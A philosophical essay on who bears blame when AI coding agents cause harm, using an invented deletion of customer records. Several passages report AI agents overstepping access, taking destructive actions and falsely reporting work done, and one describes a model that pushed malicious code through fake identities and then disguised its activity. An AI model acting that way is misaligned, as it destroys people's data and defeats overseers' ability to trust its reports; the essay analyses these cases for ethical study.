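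His example counts against the inference from step 4 to step 5. Matthias looks for control over the particular action and finds none, but somebody still controlled whether to use the machine. Matthias partly anticipates this in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without properly advertising their dangers, but he calls this a different point. The difference seems small to a victim who wants to know whether anybody wronged them.

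Still, knowing that a machine might do harm can't be enough for blame. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, make this objection to Taddeo and Blanchard's "moral gambit", the proposal that people who deploy a machine knowing it might go wrong thereby accept responsibility for what it does. They point out that a traveller who knows muggings happen but takes due care is not responsible for being mugged. The analogy is imperfect, because the traveller is the victim and there is a mugger to blame, but it does show that blame requires a risk that was wrong to take. An employer probably takes such a risk if it gives an agent full access to its only copy of the customer records, but probably not if it lets the agent work on a copy.

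Tracing assigns blame for a harm by looking to an earlier choice, as with Montminy's drowsy driver. On this view, the control in step 1 does not have to exist at the moment of harm. In the original deletion, blame could be traced to several earlier choices, including the developer's habit of approving commands without reading them and the employer's failure to remove the password. In the careful version, every earlier choice was reasonable, so there is no earlier fault to trace.

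Tracing also matters to people who design human oversight. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard called meaningful human control, which requires at least one person involved in designing or operating a system to understand what it can do and be in a suitable position to bear responsibility for it. A developer clicking through approval requests may not meet that standard. Baum and colleagues argue that anyone supervising a busy agent should do much of the work beforehand, by setting limits and saying when the agent must ask, and afterwards, by inspecting what it did. A supervisor who sets careless limits or skips the inspection can be to blame even for an action they could not have foreseen. If the limits were sound but the agent's software failed to apply them, Baum and colleagues think the provider should answer for the failure.

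How much an overseer can change also matters. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which an AI system narrowed human overseers' choice of interventions to six, four, two or one. Narrowing the options did not change how much responsibility participants assigned to the AI or its developers. Participants' judgements do not settle who deserves blame, but they suggest that a badly designed oversight job could leave responsibility assigned to nobody.

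### Whether past incidents make harm foreseeable

When Matthias says that nobody can predict a learning machine's behaviour, he means its particular actions. He accepts in a footnote that statistical prediction is possible, but argues that knowing, say, that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance doesn't guarantee against errors, and so doesn't help to settle responsibility.

That seems wrong. A drunk driver can't predict whom they will hit, or whether they will hit anyone, but is still to blame for driving. People take precautions against kinds of harm, so they need to know which kinds are likely, not exactly when each will happen.

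Some kinds of failure by AI agents are now well known. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which Shapira and others tested live agents and catalogued eleven types of failure. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, took destructive actions on computer systems and reported tasks as finished when they weren't. The Replit deletion was also public. A company that sells or deploys a coding agent can hardly be surprised if it destroys data it can access.

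Repeated incidents therefore weaken step 4, though not equally for everyone. They count most against the provider, which is well placed to collect reports of failures, and against an employer that decides what the agent can access. A developer new to agents may not have heard of any incidents. But in Wu and colleagues' survey, most developers who knew of an incident or worrying practice still often approved some actions without close review. Those developers could not easily claim that they had never thought harm was possible.

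Danaher considers whether the law could treat building any autonomous machine capable of harm as reckless. He thinks this would probably be unfair if the designers could not reasonably have expected the machine's behaviour. Once a type of failure has been in the news several times, it becomes hard for designers to argue that they could not have expected it.

Even after these incidents, a harm may be unforeseeable if it comes from an interaction between tools that nobody has seen before, as in the careful version. A record of past failures can even help a careful company, if it shows that such failures are rare and that the company took the precautions that usually work.

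### Moral luck

Suppose two developers each approve a deletion command without reading it. One command deletes a temporary table, and the other deletes the customers' records. The developers were equally careless, but most people would probably blame the second one more. Philosophers call this moral luck, meaning that how much blame a person receives depends partly on things they did not control.

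Moral luck challenges step 1. People who accept it think the second developer deserves more blame because of an outcome that developer did not fully control, so on their view a lack of control doesn't always excuse. People who reject it blame both developers equally for not reading the command, and don't think the loss calls for further blame. No blame is missing on either view. A culpability gap is therefore more plausible when nobody was careless.

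Nyholm discusses Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's argument that all users of automated cars create the same kind of risk, and that it is a matter of luck whose car hurts somebody. They would hold the users responsible as a group, through a tax or compulsory insurance. A similar fund could compensate people harmed by coding agents, though Nyholm doubts that it would satisfy people who want someone to blame.

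Baum and colleagues point out that when limits are set in advance, a supervisor still depends on luck, but now it is luck about whether those limits cover the situations that arise. They deny that a limit that proves inadequate must have been set carelessly.

### Taking responsibility without fault

In the careful version, somebody might still volunteer to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, under which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for what military robots do. A company's head of technology could make the same promise about its coding agents. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke call blank check responsibility basically a form of scapegoating. Customers would know whom to approach, but it is hard to see how the promise could make a careful person deserve blame.

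Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke argue that people have a right to act freely because they can respect the same right in others and can bear blame if they violate it. A machine can do neither, so it has no such right and acts on one borrowed from its user. The user is therefore responsible before the machine does anything, which challenges step 5. But a developer at work uses the agent for an employer, on the employer's systems, so it isn't obvious whose right the agent has borrowed. Matthias would also ask why it is fair to blame users for actions they could not control.

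In *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, Kiener (2022) assumes for the sake of argument that some AI systems create responsibility gaps, and asks whether people can close them by choice. His work with Baum and colleagues develops a milder form of responsibility called strict moral answerability. An answerable person has a duty to give others reasons for what they did, and the duty is strict because it applies whether or not they were at fault.

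Baum and colleagues give the example of the head of a research group whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour and sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. She owes others an answer for this, even if she can't reconstruct why the agent did it. She may be able to justify her instructions as adequate, or admit that they fell short and show that she couldn't reasonably have known. If she can do neither, she is open to blame.

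The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person can answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, and that they had no such opportunity if the harm was unforeseeable. Kiener replies that they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm. Someone whose role requires such precautions had that opportunity even if the particular accident surprised them.

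This reply denies that all responsibility requires the control in step 1, but leaves open whether blame does. In the careful version, the developer and the provider could each owe the customers a full account of their precautions, because one party's duty to answer does not reduce the other's. That deals with much of the accountability problem, but it gives the customers nobody to blame and doesn't decide who pays. Baum and colleagues also limit their account to one person supervising one or more agents. They say it needs more work before it can cover institutions or shared supervision, and most software companies involve both.

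### Accidents and missing culprits

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Tigard rejects the search for ways to bridge a responsibility gap and describes moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process that can take in new technologies. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also denies that autonomous AI causes such a gap.

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), trace much of the dispute to an older disagreement. One side thinks that certain facts, such as whether a person had control, make that person responsible, and that others should hold them responsible only if those facts are true. The other side thinks that people are responsible because of our practices of holding them responsible, which include reactions such as resentment. Oimann and Tollon found no author who took the second view and also believed in a responsibility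 gap.

Defenders of the second view dispute step 1 because they think control matters only as far as our practices make it matter. But a practice can be mistaken. If most people began blaming small children for serious wrongs, the children would not become responsible. Defenders usually reply that blame must also be fitting. They then have to explain why blaming the developer in the careful version is or isn't fitting, which is hard to do without mentioning what the developer could have known or controlled.

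Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that machines will sometimes cause harm with nobody to blame, but deny that this is new or always a moral problem. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates this if it has made the risks as low as feasible and protected each person exposed to them. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome.

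Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argue that if the risk from using a machine stays below a tolerable level, the harms it still causes can count as accidents for which nobody is responsible. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke reply that an employee who makes fewer mistakes than average is still responsible for any wrong they commit. That's true, but a mistake made despite due care is not obviously a wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's objection to Simpson and Müller is harder to answer. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people are still arguing about what it means for AI. Until they settle it, a company could describe almost any deletion as an accident. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that if people can regularly escape blame this way, they have less reason to be careful.

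The careful version still looks like a real accident, much like the loss of the first Mars vehicle. The customers are owed an explanation and perhaps compensation, but nobody seems to deserve blame. Once the company had published what happened, though, the next company to connect the same two tools could no longer use the excuse that nobody had seen it before.

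## Whether the machine is a tool, a partner or an agent

The argument for a responsibility gap depends partly on how independently machines act. Someone who sees a coding agent as a tool will look for the person who misused it, while someone who sees it as an agent in its own right may ask whether it deserves some of the blame. Nyholm accepts that many machines have agency, the capacity to act towards goals, but thinks they exercise it as subordinate partners of people.

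### Nyholm's ladder of agency

Nyholm sorts kinds of agency by what a system can do. Each kind adds something to the one before, like the rungs of a ladder:

- Basic agency is pursuing a goal in response to one's surroundings. A robot has it if it roams a room looking for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket.
- Principled agency is pursuing a goal within rules, as players do in a sport.
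- Supervised and deferential agency adds an authority, such as a referee, who watches and can step in.
- Responsible agency adds the ability to understand criticism, and to defend one's conduct or change it on the basis of principles.

An automated car reaches the level of supervised agency but no higher level. It finds its way to a destination and follows traffic rules, and a driver or an engineer can overrule it, but it cannot discuss the reasons for what it did. A small child is at about the same level, though the child can do many more things.

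Unlike the car, the child can also act on its own initiative. A child who plays with its toys while its parents watch is acting on its own. If a parent tells the child to rake the leaves and watches to make sure it does the job properly, Nyholm regards the raking as something they do together, even though the child does most of the work. A car never chooses its own destination, so all its driving is a joint activity, like the raking.

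Responsibility then falls on the partner who starts and supervises the activity and is capable of responsible agency. Nyholm imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but hardly anyone would blame the child, because the robbery was the adult's idea and the adult would step in if needed.

### Two crashes and five questions

Two accidents in 2016 show why it can be hard to say which human partner is responsible. In February a Google self-driving car hit a bus in California, but nobody was hurt. Google admitted that it bore "some responsibility" and promised better software. In May a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had not detected, and the man in the car died. Tesla expressed sympathy but stressed that the customer was "always in control and responsible". It also promised better sensors.

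Nyholm thinks each response suits a certain kind of arrangement. The person in the car is responsible if they supervise the driving and can take over, and engineers are responsible if they monitor the car and keep adjusting how it drives. But Tesla's promise to improve its sensors suggests that its engineers were supervising the car too. Nyholm recognises that an owner may set the destination while the manufacturer determines how the car gets there. He doesn't settle who is more responsible in that case, but he proposes five questions to ask. The table adapts them to the invented deletion.

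| Question | Answer for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Who supervises and controls it? | The developer |
| Who can start it, take over or stop it? | The developer, and the employer by cutting off its access |
| Whose preferences about how to work does it follow? | Largely the provider's, through training and default settings |
| Who is best placed to watch what it does? | The developer for this command, the provider for patterns across many users |
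| Who understands roughly how it works? | Mainly the provider |

Nyholm would also consider ownership and people's roles, which bring in the employer as the owner of the database.

In *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* (2019), de Jong objects that the answers can point to different people, as they do here. An owner and a manufacturer each work with the same car for their own purposes, but they are not on one team or in one chain of command. Identifying everyone involved may therefore not show who is responsible for what. De Jong adds that if each person gets a little blame, the total may be less than the harm seems to call for.

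The lack of a shared plan is a problem for Nyholm's view, since the provider in the deletion case had probably never heard of the customer database. But uncertainty about how to divide responsibility doesn't mean that nobody is responsible. Blame also may not come in a fixed amount that people share. If two guards fall asleep on duty and something is stolen, each can be fully to blame for the theft.

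### Using a machine as an instrument

In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler (2020) accepts that machines have supervised agency but denies that people and machines act together. Two strangers who happen to walk side by side are not going for a walk together, because they have no shared intention. Philosophers disagree about what a shared intention requires, and Köhler goes through the main accounts.

Margaret Gilbert argues that people who act together take on obligations to each other, which a machine can do only if it can have obligations. John Searle thinks each person must have an intention of the form "we intend", and he regards the capacity for such intentions as biologically basic. Michael Bratman's account is the least demanding. For Anna and Ben to paint a house together, each must intend that they paint it. Each must also intend that they do it because of both their intentions and through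 plans that fit together, and all this must be common knowledge between them.

A machine might in principle meet Bratman's conditions, but Köhler argues that a car can do its job without meeting them. The passenger intends to use the car to get home, and the car has the goal of reaching an address, but neither has to intend that they drive there together. Putting the passenger in charge doesn't change this. Scott Shapiro has suggested a version of Bratman's account for hierarchies, in which the authority's orders shape the subordinate's plans, but it still requires a shared intention.

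A coding agent comes closer than a car to acting together with its user. It drafts a plan, and when the developer edits the plan, the agent adjusts its next steps to fit. But an agent whose only goal was to produce code the developer would accept could do the same, so this behaviour doesn't establish a shared intention.

Köhler proposes that people are responsible for what machines do in the way they are responsible for using an instrument, including a living one such as a police dog. A trainer who supplies the dog must train it well enough for the job, make it reasonably controllable and warn the handler about the risks. The handler must know those risks and protect bystanders. Anyone who fails in these duties is responsible if something goes wrong. Köhler argues that the designers and users of AI should meet stricter standards because they have more control over a machine than over an animal.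 That may be true of designers, but it is less clear for users, because a handler can get to know one dog over years, while a provider can replace the model behind a coding agent at any time.

On this view, whether the instrument is an agent makes no difference to the user's responsibility. If a dog and a randomly behaving machine each have a five percent chance of hurting a bystander, using one is as bad as using the other. The user's responsibility depends on what they expose to the risk. Nobody needs to predict a chess program's moves, because a bad move hurts no one, but sending an unpredictable armed robot into combat is reckless. A coding agent can resemble either example, depending on whether it can access live data.

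Köhler points out that Nyholm's five questions are what anyone would ask after an accident with an instrument, so the same people will usually be responsible under both theories. But Köhler's theory is less vulnerable to de Jong's objection, because a dog's trainer and its handler can have duties without a shared plan. In the deletion case, the provider would be responsible if it had not adequately tested how the agent handles passwords, or had not warned users about it. The developer would be responsible for approving the command without reading it. Köhler's theory doesn't specify how much responsibility each has.

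### Agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders allow machines a larger moral role than Nyholm does. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they argue that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. It has to be interactive, autonomous and adaptable, meaning it responds to stimuli, can change its state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes.

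Whether something meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning which of its features an observer considers. A developer may think a coding agent meets all three, because it keeps working after the request and tries another approach when a test fails. An engineer who looks only at the model sees a fixed program that turns input into output, and may find it neither autonomous nor adaptable.

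Floridi and Sanders then define morality as a threshold on what the observer can measure. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold is that no live customer records disappear, one deletion makes the coding agent evil. A company could use this definition to judge an agent's behaviour unacceptable and withdraw the agent without deciding whether it has a mind. But "evil" in this sense implies no blame, so the definition leaves open who should answer to the customers.

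The philosopher Deborah Johnson thinks this gives machines too much credit. Her *Computer systems* (2006) starts from a standard account on which an action has five parts: an agent has mental states, including an intention to act; an outward event occurs; the mental states cause it; it has an effect; and the effect falls on someone it can help or harm. Johnson argues that computers can meet all of these requirements except having mental states.

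Johnson considers the intention to act especially important. John and Jack might have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, but only John forms the intention to shoot her. Johnson attributes this difference to human freedom, which she admits is somewhat mysterious. Some learning programs are also unpredictable, but she argues that nobody can know whether they are unpredictable in the way people are.

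That seems a good reason for doubt, but not for her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents by themselves. Moreover, Fischer's guidance control does not require that a person could have done otherwise, so anyone who accepts his account need not settle whether a machine is free before asking whether it responds to reasons.

Johnson is more convincing about where a machine's behaviour comes from. Designers build computers to respond to inputs in certain ways, and users put them to work, so the machines carry human intentions. She gives the example of a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. She says the same about a program that learns better ways of breaking into computers. If its designer and user don't know exactly what it will do,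 they are taking a risk.

*Computers as Surrogate Agents* (Johnson and Powers, 2009) develops the idea that a computer can act as a surrogate by performing tasks on a person's behalf. This describes a coding agent quite well. But a provider builds a coding agent to do almost anything a developer might ask, whereas a landmine, for example, does only one thing. The provider's intentions therefore explain less about a particular deletion by the agent than a mine designer's intentions explain about an explosion.

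### What it would take to blame a machine

If machines have to meet the same conditions as people, a machine deserves blame only if it had enough control and awareness, and could recognise moral reasons and act on them. James Moor, whose classification appears in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reserves the term "full ethical agent" for a machine that can make ethical judgements and reasonably justify them. An autopilot designed to be safe falls well short of this standard.

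Many philosophers also require consciousness for moral agency. In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* (2009), Himma argues that it makes no sense to praise or censure something that cannot feel pride or shame, however sophisticated its computations. Sparrow similarly claims that a machine must be able to suffer before anyone can punish it.

Defenders of machine agency can reply that minds need not be made of brain tissue. According to functionalism, a theory of mind that Köhler and Nyholm both adopt for their arguments, a state counts as a belief or an intention if it plays the right causal role. Köhler's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. It chooses moves by combining states that track the position on the board with a state that directs it towards winning. If functionalism is right, Johnson is wrong to deny that computers have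 mental states. But AlphaGo Zero doesn't deserve blame for anything, so having beliefs and goals is not enough to make a machine blameworthy.

Chai and Railton compare AI agents with corporations to argue for holding the agents accountable. The law can fine a company or break it up, even though it has no single mind and no moral emotions, because it pursues goals, can follow or violate norms, and responds to incentives. They suggest that limiting an AI agent's resources or freedom of action could work as a penalty. For the near future, they place responsibility with the producer or the user, but they expect this to become harder to justify as agents grow more independent, for instance when an automated car has passed every safety standard and its human co-pilot was careful.

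This argument supports controlling AI agents better than it supports blaming them. People restrain a dangerous dog without thinking it deserves punishment. Fining a company affects people who can change how it behaves, but a model usually learns nothing when a coding agent's access is cut off, unless somebody uses the incident in later training. Chai and Railton themselves note that it may be hard to identify what to penalise, since several agents can take part in one process and providers keep updating and replacing them.

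Sceptics also warn against inferring too much about a system from what it writes. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) distinguishes a system whose outputs people can judge by moral standards from one that is itself an agent. A deletion command can be reckless in the sense that a responsible person would not have issued it, even if the system that generated it was not capable of recklessness.

### Where a coding agent stands

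A 2026 coding agent has basic agency. Chai and Railton describe agents along seven dimensions: representing the environment, pursuing goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning and acting autonomously. Coding agents plan and make decisions well, but the engineer still specifies the task.

It is less certain that a coding agent has principled agency, because it gets many of its rules as written instructions, whereas engineers program a car to follow traffic rules strictly. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 philosophical papers on AI agents to draw lessons for software teams. It reports that developers already write ethical requirements into agents' configuration files, but that nobody knows whether agents follow them. It also describes a hypothetical agent that is allowed to work in only one folder and finds a password outside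 it. The rule alone may not settle whether the agent should fix the problem, report it or leave it alone. The agent in the invented deletion made a worse choice than any of these.

A coding agent has supervised agency when a developer can reject its commands or interrupt it. The amount of supervision depends on the settings and the developer's habits. Cheong and colleagues borrow a distinction between technical autonomy (working without help) and decisional autonomy (having the final say). An agent could write a whole feature alone and still only propose that the team adopt it. The researchers recommend that teams separate what an agent may do alone from what it may only propose, but they have not tested this advice with software teams.

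*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) classifies agency by type rather than degree. Agency can be moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. A company's legal agency is conventional, but individual moral agency in a non-human is controversial, and Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system has it. Legal agency is the ability to create or change rights and duties by acting, and a legislature could in principle grant it to an AI system without deciding that the system deserves blame.

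### Whether giving reasons is enough

It is harder to judge whether a coding agent qualifies as a responsible agent. Nyholm was writing in 2017 about cars, which could not take part in a discussion, whereas a coding agent can. If a developer asks why it used the live password, it can offer an explanation. If the developer objects, it can concede the point and write a safer command, or argue that the objection is mistaken. On the surface, this meets Nyholm's definition. He defines agency by what a system can do, so he can't dismiss the conversation just because a machine produced it.

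But the definition requires the agent to understand criticism and to act on principles, and an agent might reply fluently without doing either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that AI outputs can look reasoned or morally appropriate when the processes behind them do not support that reading. The overview also notes that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint, whereas Nyholm's responsible agent can defend its position against criticism. If an agent defends a deletion only until the developer objects, and would have apologised just as readily for a correct one, it is not defending principles of its own.

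A developer can learn more by changing the reasons and seeing whether the agent's conduct changes, much as Fischer's test does for people. For example, the developer could tell the agent that the records belong to real customers and see whether it still proposes deleting them. How an agent responds to objections also matters. Fourie describes a 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created fake identities and tried to get a software project's maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

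A responsible agent in Nyholm's sense would have defended its conduct or changed it, but this model disguised what it had done. People do this too, so a single incident can't show that a system lacks responsible agency. It is still a reason not to accept an agent's answer to criticism without checking it.

Corrections also tend not to last. A person who accepts criticism should behave differently afterwards, but a coding agent may repeat the mistake in a new session unless someone has saved the correction or the provider has retrained the model. For now, coding agents seem to resemble responsible agents without fully meeting Nyholm's definition. This could change, because the definition does not rule out a machine whose conduct reliably follows the reasons it gives.

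*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a system's standing to take part in giving and judging reasons depends on whether people confer it, not on the system's capacities. That would explain why nobody feels obliged to justify themselves to a coding agent before closing the session. But people can confer standing badly. If a company accepted its agent's apologies in place of its managers', customers could reasonably complain that nobody had answered to them.

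### What this changes for the developer

If the agent only resembles a responsible agent, a developer may rely on its assurance that a command is safe as they would on a gauge reading, to the extent that it has proved accurate. The provider may be at fault if the assurance is misleading. The agent's explanation after a loss is a clue to check against the logs, not an admission. Cheong and colleagues warn that a phrase such as "the agent decided" doesn't identify an accountable person. They advise teams to record which agent and configuration produced a change and who approved it.

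If the agent is responsible, the developer can trust it more as one trusts a colleague, and may have been wronged if it gave a careless assurance. In the careful version of the deletion, where no person was at fault, the agent might be to blame if it had been careless. The developer would also take on obligations to the agent. Nyholm thinks responsible agents owe each other justifications, so giving the agent orders without justifying them might no longer be acceptable.

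Responsibility for the original deletion would change much less. In Nyholm's example, an adult and a child rob a bank together and the adult bears all the blame, but that blame would not be halved if the accomplice were also an adult. A manager who signs a deletion order without reading it is still at fault, even if the employee who drafted it should have known better.

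## Actions produced by people and machines together

Nyholm calls a machine a partner and Köhler calls it an instrument, but both begin with a person and a machine and ask how the two are related. Supporters of distributed agency begin with the action, identify everything that had to work together to produce it, and hold that the whole combination acted. In the deletion case, that combination would include the stored password as well as the developer and the coding agent.

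### A citizen with a gun

The best-known example comes from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, whose *Pandora's Hope* (1999) starts from two slogans in the American argument over gun control. Campaigners for control say that guns kill people, as if a gun could turn a good citizen into a killer. The National Rifle Association replies that people kill people, as if a gun merely sped up what its owner would have done anyway. Latour admits that he is caricaturing both sides. He thinks both wrongly assume that the person and the gun each have a fixed character before they come together.

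Latour argues that "responsibility for action must be shared among the various actants", where an actant is anything, human or not, that contributes to an action. His example is an angry person who wants revenge but isn't strong enough to take it, so they pick up a gun. They may do exactly what they had planned, using the gun as just a tool, but Latour thinks it is more common for a new goal to appear, so that a person who only wanted to injure someone now wants to kill. He attributes the killing to a new composite, the citizen-gun. By the same reasoning, he says that the U.S. Air Force flies, rather than its B-52 bombers, because flying also takes airports, launch pads and much else.

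He gives a gentler example of a changed goal. Drivers on a campus road ought to slow down to avoid endangering students. After the university installs a speed bump, they slow down to protect their cars' suspension. The chancellor is satisfied either way because the cars slow down.

Approval requests can change people's goals too, but here the employer should care which goal the developer has, and the approval log doesn't show it. A developer may leave the requests on to protect the company's data, but by the twentieth request of the morning may only want to make it go away.

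Latour's account explains this kind of change well, but it is much weaker on blame. The gun example describes only what each part contributes to the killing, regardless of whether the gun knew or controlled anything. "Responsibility" in his conclusion could just mean causation, as it did when Hart's captain insisted that the storms were responsible for the loss of his ship.

### Finding a ship's position

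The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins applied a similar idea to thinking. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he draws on his studies of navigation teams aboard U.S. Navy ships in the 1980s and treats the whole team as one computing system.

Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* summarises how the team worked. When the ship was near land, about five people had to plot its position every few minutes. Two of them pointed telescopic sights at landmarks and telephoned the directions to a colleague, who wrote them in a log. Another drew the two lines of sight on the chart, and the ship was where the lines crossed. Each job was easy for the person doing it, and together the jobs made up a calculation that nobody had carried out alone.

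Hutchins argues that a group can have abilities and weaknesses that nobody could predict from its members. He also simulated groups of neural networks and found that more communication between them did not always help.

Blomberg is more cautious about what this implies. Hutchins attributes perception, memory and even confirmation bias to the team as a whole, which seems to require that a system of people and instruments has some agency of its own. Other philosophers accept that the team computes but see nothing to gain from calling the process thinking.

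Even if the team does think, it may still be possible to locate a mistake. If someone sights the wrong church tower, the wrong bearing is in the log next to the correct one. The navigators' procedure breaks the work into steps small enough for a colleague to check each one. In the deletion case, the model went from "clear out the old test records" to a finished command for the live database, so the developer saw only the end of the process and had one chance to catch the error.

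### Splitting agency into parts

Latour and Hutchins both widen the boundaries of what counts as the actor. In *Distributed Agency*, edited with Paul Kockelman, N. J. Enfield (2017) instead divides agency into elements that different parties can hold. The book relates intentionality, causality, flexibility and accountability to one another, and Enfield and Kockelman describe agency as causality that is both flexible and accountable.

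The approach has a parallel in grammar. Enfield (2007), in *Comment on 'Agency'*, points out that some languages spread the features of a sentence's subject across different parts of a clause, though English speakers may think of the subject as a single thing. He suggests that cultures may also differ in how they distribute the elements of agency.

Three of these elements are especially useful here: control (deciding whether and when something happens), composition (deciding what form it takes) and accountability (being the one others expect to answer for it). A speechwriter may compose a president's speech, but the president controls its delivery and answers for the words. In the deletion case, the agent composed the command and the developer controlled whether it ran, but the employer, which did neither, must answer to the customers.

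The distribution of agency can also change from step to step. Anya Bernstein makes this point about bureaucracy in *Agency in State Agencies* (2017), where agency alternates between individual and collective as work moves through an office. Similarly, several people and agents may shape a software change, then one person signs for it, and then it belongs to the project.

This version of distributed agency is the easiest to reconcile with ordinary ideas about blame because it treats accountability as a separate element. A party can contribute a great deal to an action without having to answer for it. The president's speechwriter is one example, and a coding agent may be another.

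### Whether the car shares the blame

F. Allan Hanson, an anthropologist, goes further than dividing up agency. He argues that moral responsibility belongs to combinations of people and things:

1. Moral responsibility for an act lies with whatever performed it.
2. If an act requires both people and things, then the whole combination performed it.
3. So the whole combination is morally responsible.

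Hanson (2008), in *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency*, argues that people and the objects they act with share moral responsibility. The argument rests on consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results, and treats moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility. In the same journal issue, Giere (2008), in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*, counters that an object does not become morally responsible just because the outcome could not have happened without it, and that adopting consequentialism does not by itself change this.

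Giere seems right. A consequentialist can say that losing the customers' records was bad, but needs a further rule to get from a bad result to a responsible party. A rule that every necessary cause is responsible would make the electricity supply responsible for the deletion. A more natural consequentialist rule would assign responsibility where doing so does some good. Blame might make a developer read the next command or make an employer move its passwords, but it won't affect a password. So applying consequentialism to the practice of blaming gives a reason not to hold most objects responsible.

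Krause makes a similar distinction in *Agency*. Hurricane Katrina caused great misery in New Orleans, but nobody holds it accountable. She argues that accountability applies only to sources of activity that can respond to ideas about what ought to be done. A coding agent is a harder case than a hurricane because retraining can change it, but the complaint still has to go to the provider, which does the retraining.

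In *Beyond the Skin Bag*, Hanson (2009) imagines two people who plan a murder together. One provokes the victim into chasing him into the street, and the other runs the victim down with a car. Hanson accepts that only the two people knew what they were doing and could have chosen otherwise, and he does not claim that the car is responsible by itself. But he argues that nobody can be responsible for running the victim down unless it happened, and it took a car to do it. He concludes that the responsibility lies with the two people and the car together.

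This avoids saying that any single object is to blame, but the conclusion still doesn't follow, because something can be necessary for a person's responsibility without sharing in it. A burglar can't be guilty of stealing a necklace unless there was a necklace to steal, but nobody would say the necklace is part of the guilty party. Hanson acknowledges that he is giving "responsibility" a new meaning. Anyone who adopts that meaning will still need another word for what is true of the murderers but not of the car.

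Hanson's best argument concerns degrees of responsibility. A girl learns to ride a bicycle, later learns to drive, and eventually becomes President of the United States, with the power to order a nuclear attack. Her responsibility grows enormously, though she is the same careful person throughout. Hanson thinks the difference must lie in the combination of person and technology, because a woman with a bicycle and a woman with nuclear weapons are different agents. A simpler explanation, which needs no composite agents, is that she has stricter duties as president because she can do more harm.

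Hanson also argues that responsibility sometimes has to go to the people and computers as a whole. Eurotransplant, for example, uses computers to rank patients waiting for donated organs. If such a system learned from experience, he thinks, it could eventually become impossible to separate what the people and the computers each contributed to a ranking. That may be so, but the people's duties would still be separate, because somebody would have had the job of testing the system and somebody else the job of deciding which hospitals could rely on it.

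He is more persuasive about remedies. When a court suspends a reckless driver's licence, it breaks up a dangerous combination of driver and car. An employer can do the same by cutting off an agent's access to live data, without first deciding who deserves blame.

### How a group can disagree with its members

Philosophers who write about group agency also hold that something larger than a person can act, but they don't count every combination of causes as an agent. A group agent, such as a company or a court, has ways of reaching decisions and acting on them. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) uses a case from legal theory to show how far those decisions can differ from what the members think.

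Three judges must decide whether to grant someone a retrial. The law requires a retrial if the original trial used inadmissible evidence or if somebody forced the person to confess.

| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Every judge is consistent. A and B each see a ground for a retrial, though not the same one, and C sees none. If the judges vote directly on whether to grant a retrial, they grant it by two votes to one, but the court has no reason to give because two of the three judges reject each ground. If they instead vote on each ground and let the result follow, the court refuses the retrial, although two of its three members think the law requires one.

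Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group that has to give consistent reasons over time can't always follow the majority on each question. It sometimes has to adopt a view that most of its members reject, and Pettit takes this as evidence that the group has a mind of its own in a modest sense. The members do all the voting, but nobody can work out the group's view just by asking what most of them think it should do.

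A software company could end up in the same position. Suppose three managers agree that an agent may use the live database only if the backups work, the permissions are narrow and the team needs the access. Each manager doubts that a different condition is met, so each privately opposes access. But each condition gets two of the three votes, so the company grants access.

### Blaming the company as well as its staff

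Pettit argues that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice with something good or bad at stake, can judge the options, and can act on that judgement. A person who partly or completely fails one of these conditions has a partial or complete excuse. A company can meet all three through its rules and meetings, even if no single member could meet them for the company's decision as a whole.

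This matters when the members have partial excuses. In the invented company, each manager could say that they opposed the access and followed a reasonable procedure. The developer who later approved the deletion could plead pressure of work. Each excuse may reduce the blame a little without removing it. If people blamed only the individuals, the total blame might be less than the decision deserved, and companies would have a reason to organise themselves so that everyone always had an excuse. Pettit would therefore hold the company responsible too. Each member would still be responsible for their own part, including their part in designing a bad procedure.

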